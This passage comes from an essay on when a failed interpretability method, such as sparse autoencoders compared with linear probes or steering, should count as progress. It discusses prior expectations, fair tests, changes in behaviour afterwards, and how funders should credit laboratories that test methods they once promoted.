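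Some evidence also suggests that simple methods already work well enough. Marks and his colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, but deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too. He counts such results partly against SAEs and partly, as with linear probes, against the need for interpretability.

How much a person should update also depends on what they had hoped for. Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He agrees that these people should update a lot. Marks, however, treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, and he believes that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague interpretability should be useful already. On that view, continued failure on today's models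 would count against interpretability as a whole.

### When a failure earns credit

A negative result counts in favour of the research only if there was a serious prior case for the method, preferably one that researchers wrote down before they saw the results. People can say after any failure that they learned the method does not work, but this means little if hardly anyone had reason to think it would. If an idea had a 2% chance of being useful, a failed test of the kind in the earlier example lowers that to about 1%, and nobody changes their plans. There was a serious prior case for SAE probes, since Smith and colleagues had specific reasons to expect them to cope better with unfamiliar requests.

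The test must also be one that the method could have passed. Kantamneni and colleagues' harder tasks met this condition better than the test on harmful requests, where the linear probe was already almost perfect. Marks would add that a test should use a method for what it does best. In his view, a fair test of SAEs lets people, not an algorithm, read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use.

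A negative result counts in favor of interpretability research only if somebody then acts differently. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that people should judge interpretability partly by what its explanations enable them to do, and the same standard suits failures. A team might leave the topic, or it might keep its method and start comparing it with strong baselines. But a team hasn't learned from a failure if it announces a lesson and then judges its next method by reconstruction error.

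Credit also depends on whether the lesson holds for new cases. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) write in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones cleanly separates SAEs' successes from their failures. A rule devised after seeing the results will usually fit them, so later evidence is a better test. The later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the rule, since SAEs did no better than simple steering at suppressing a known concept. The improvement in steering from a better choice of latents fits less well.

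Finally, funders need to consider who promoted the method. In the worked example, a laboratory that promoted the method and then tested it could claim 96 units of value for the test, although its actions as a whole left the field 132 units worse off. If funders paid only for the test, they would reward laboratories for overselling a method and debunking it later. They could avoid this by judging such a laboratory on the whole episode, given what it could have known at the start. They could still pay independent testers for the full value of the test.
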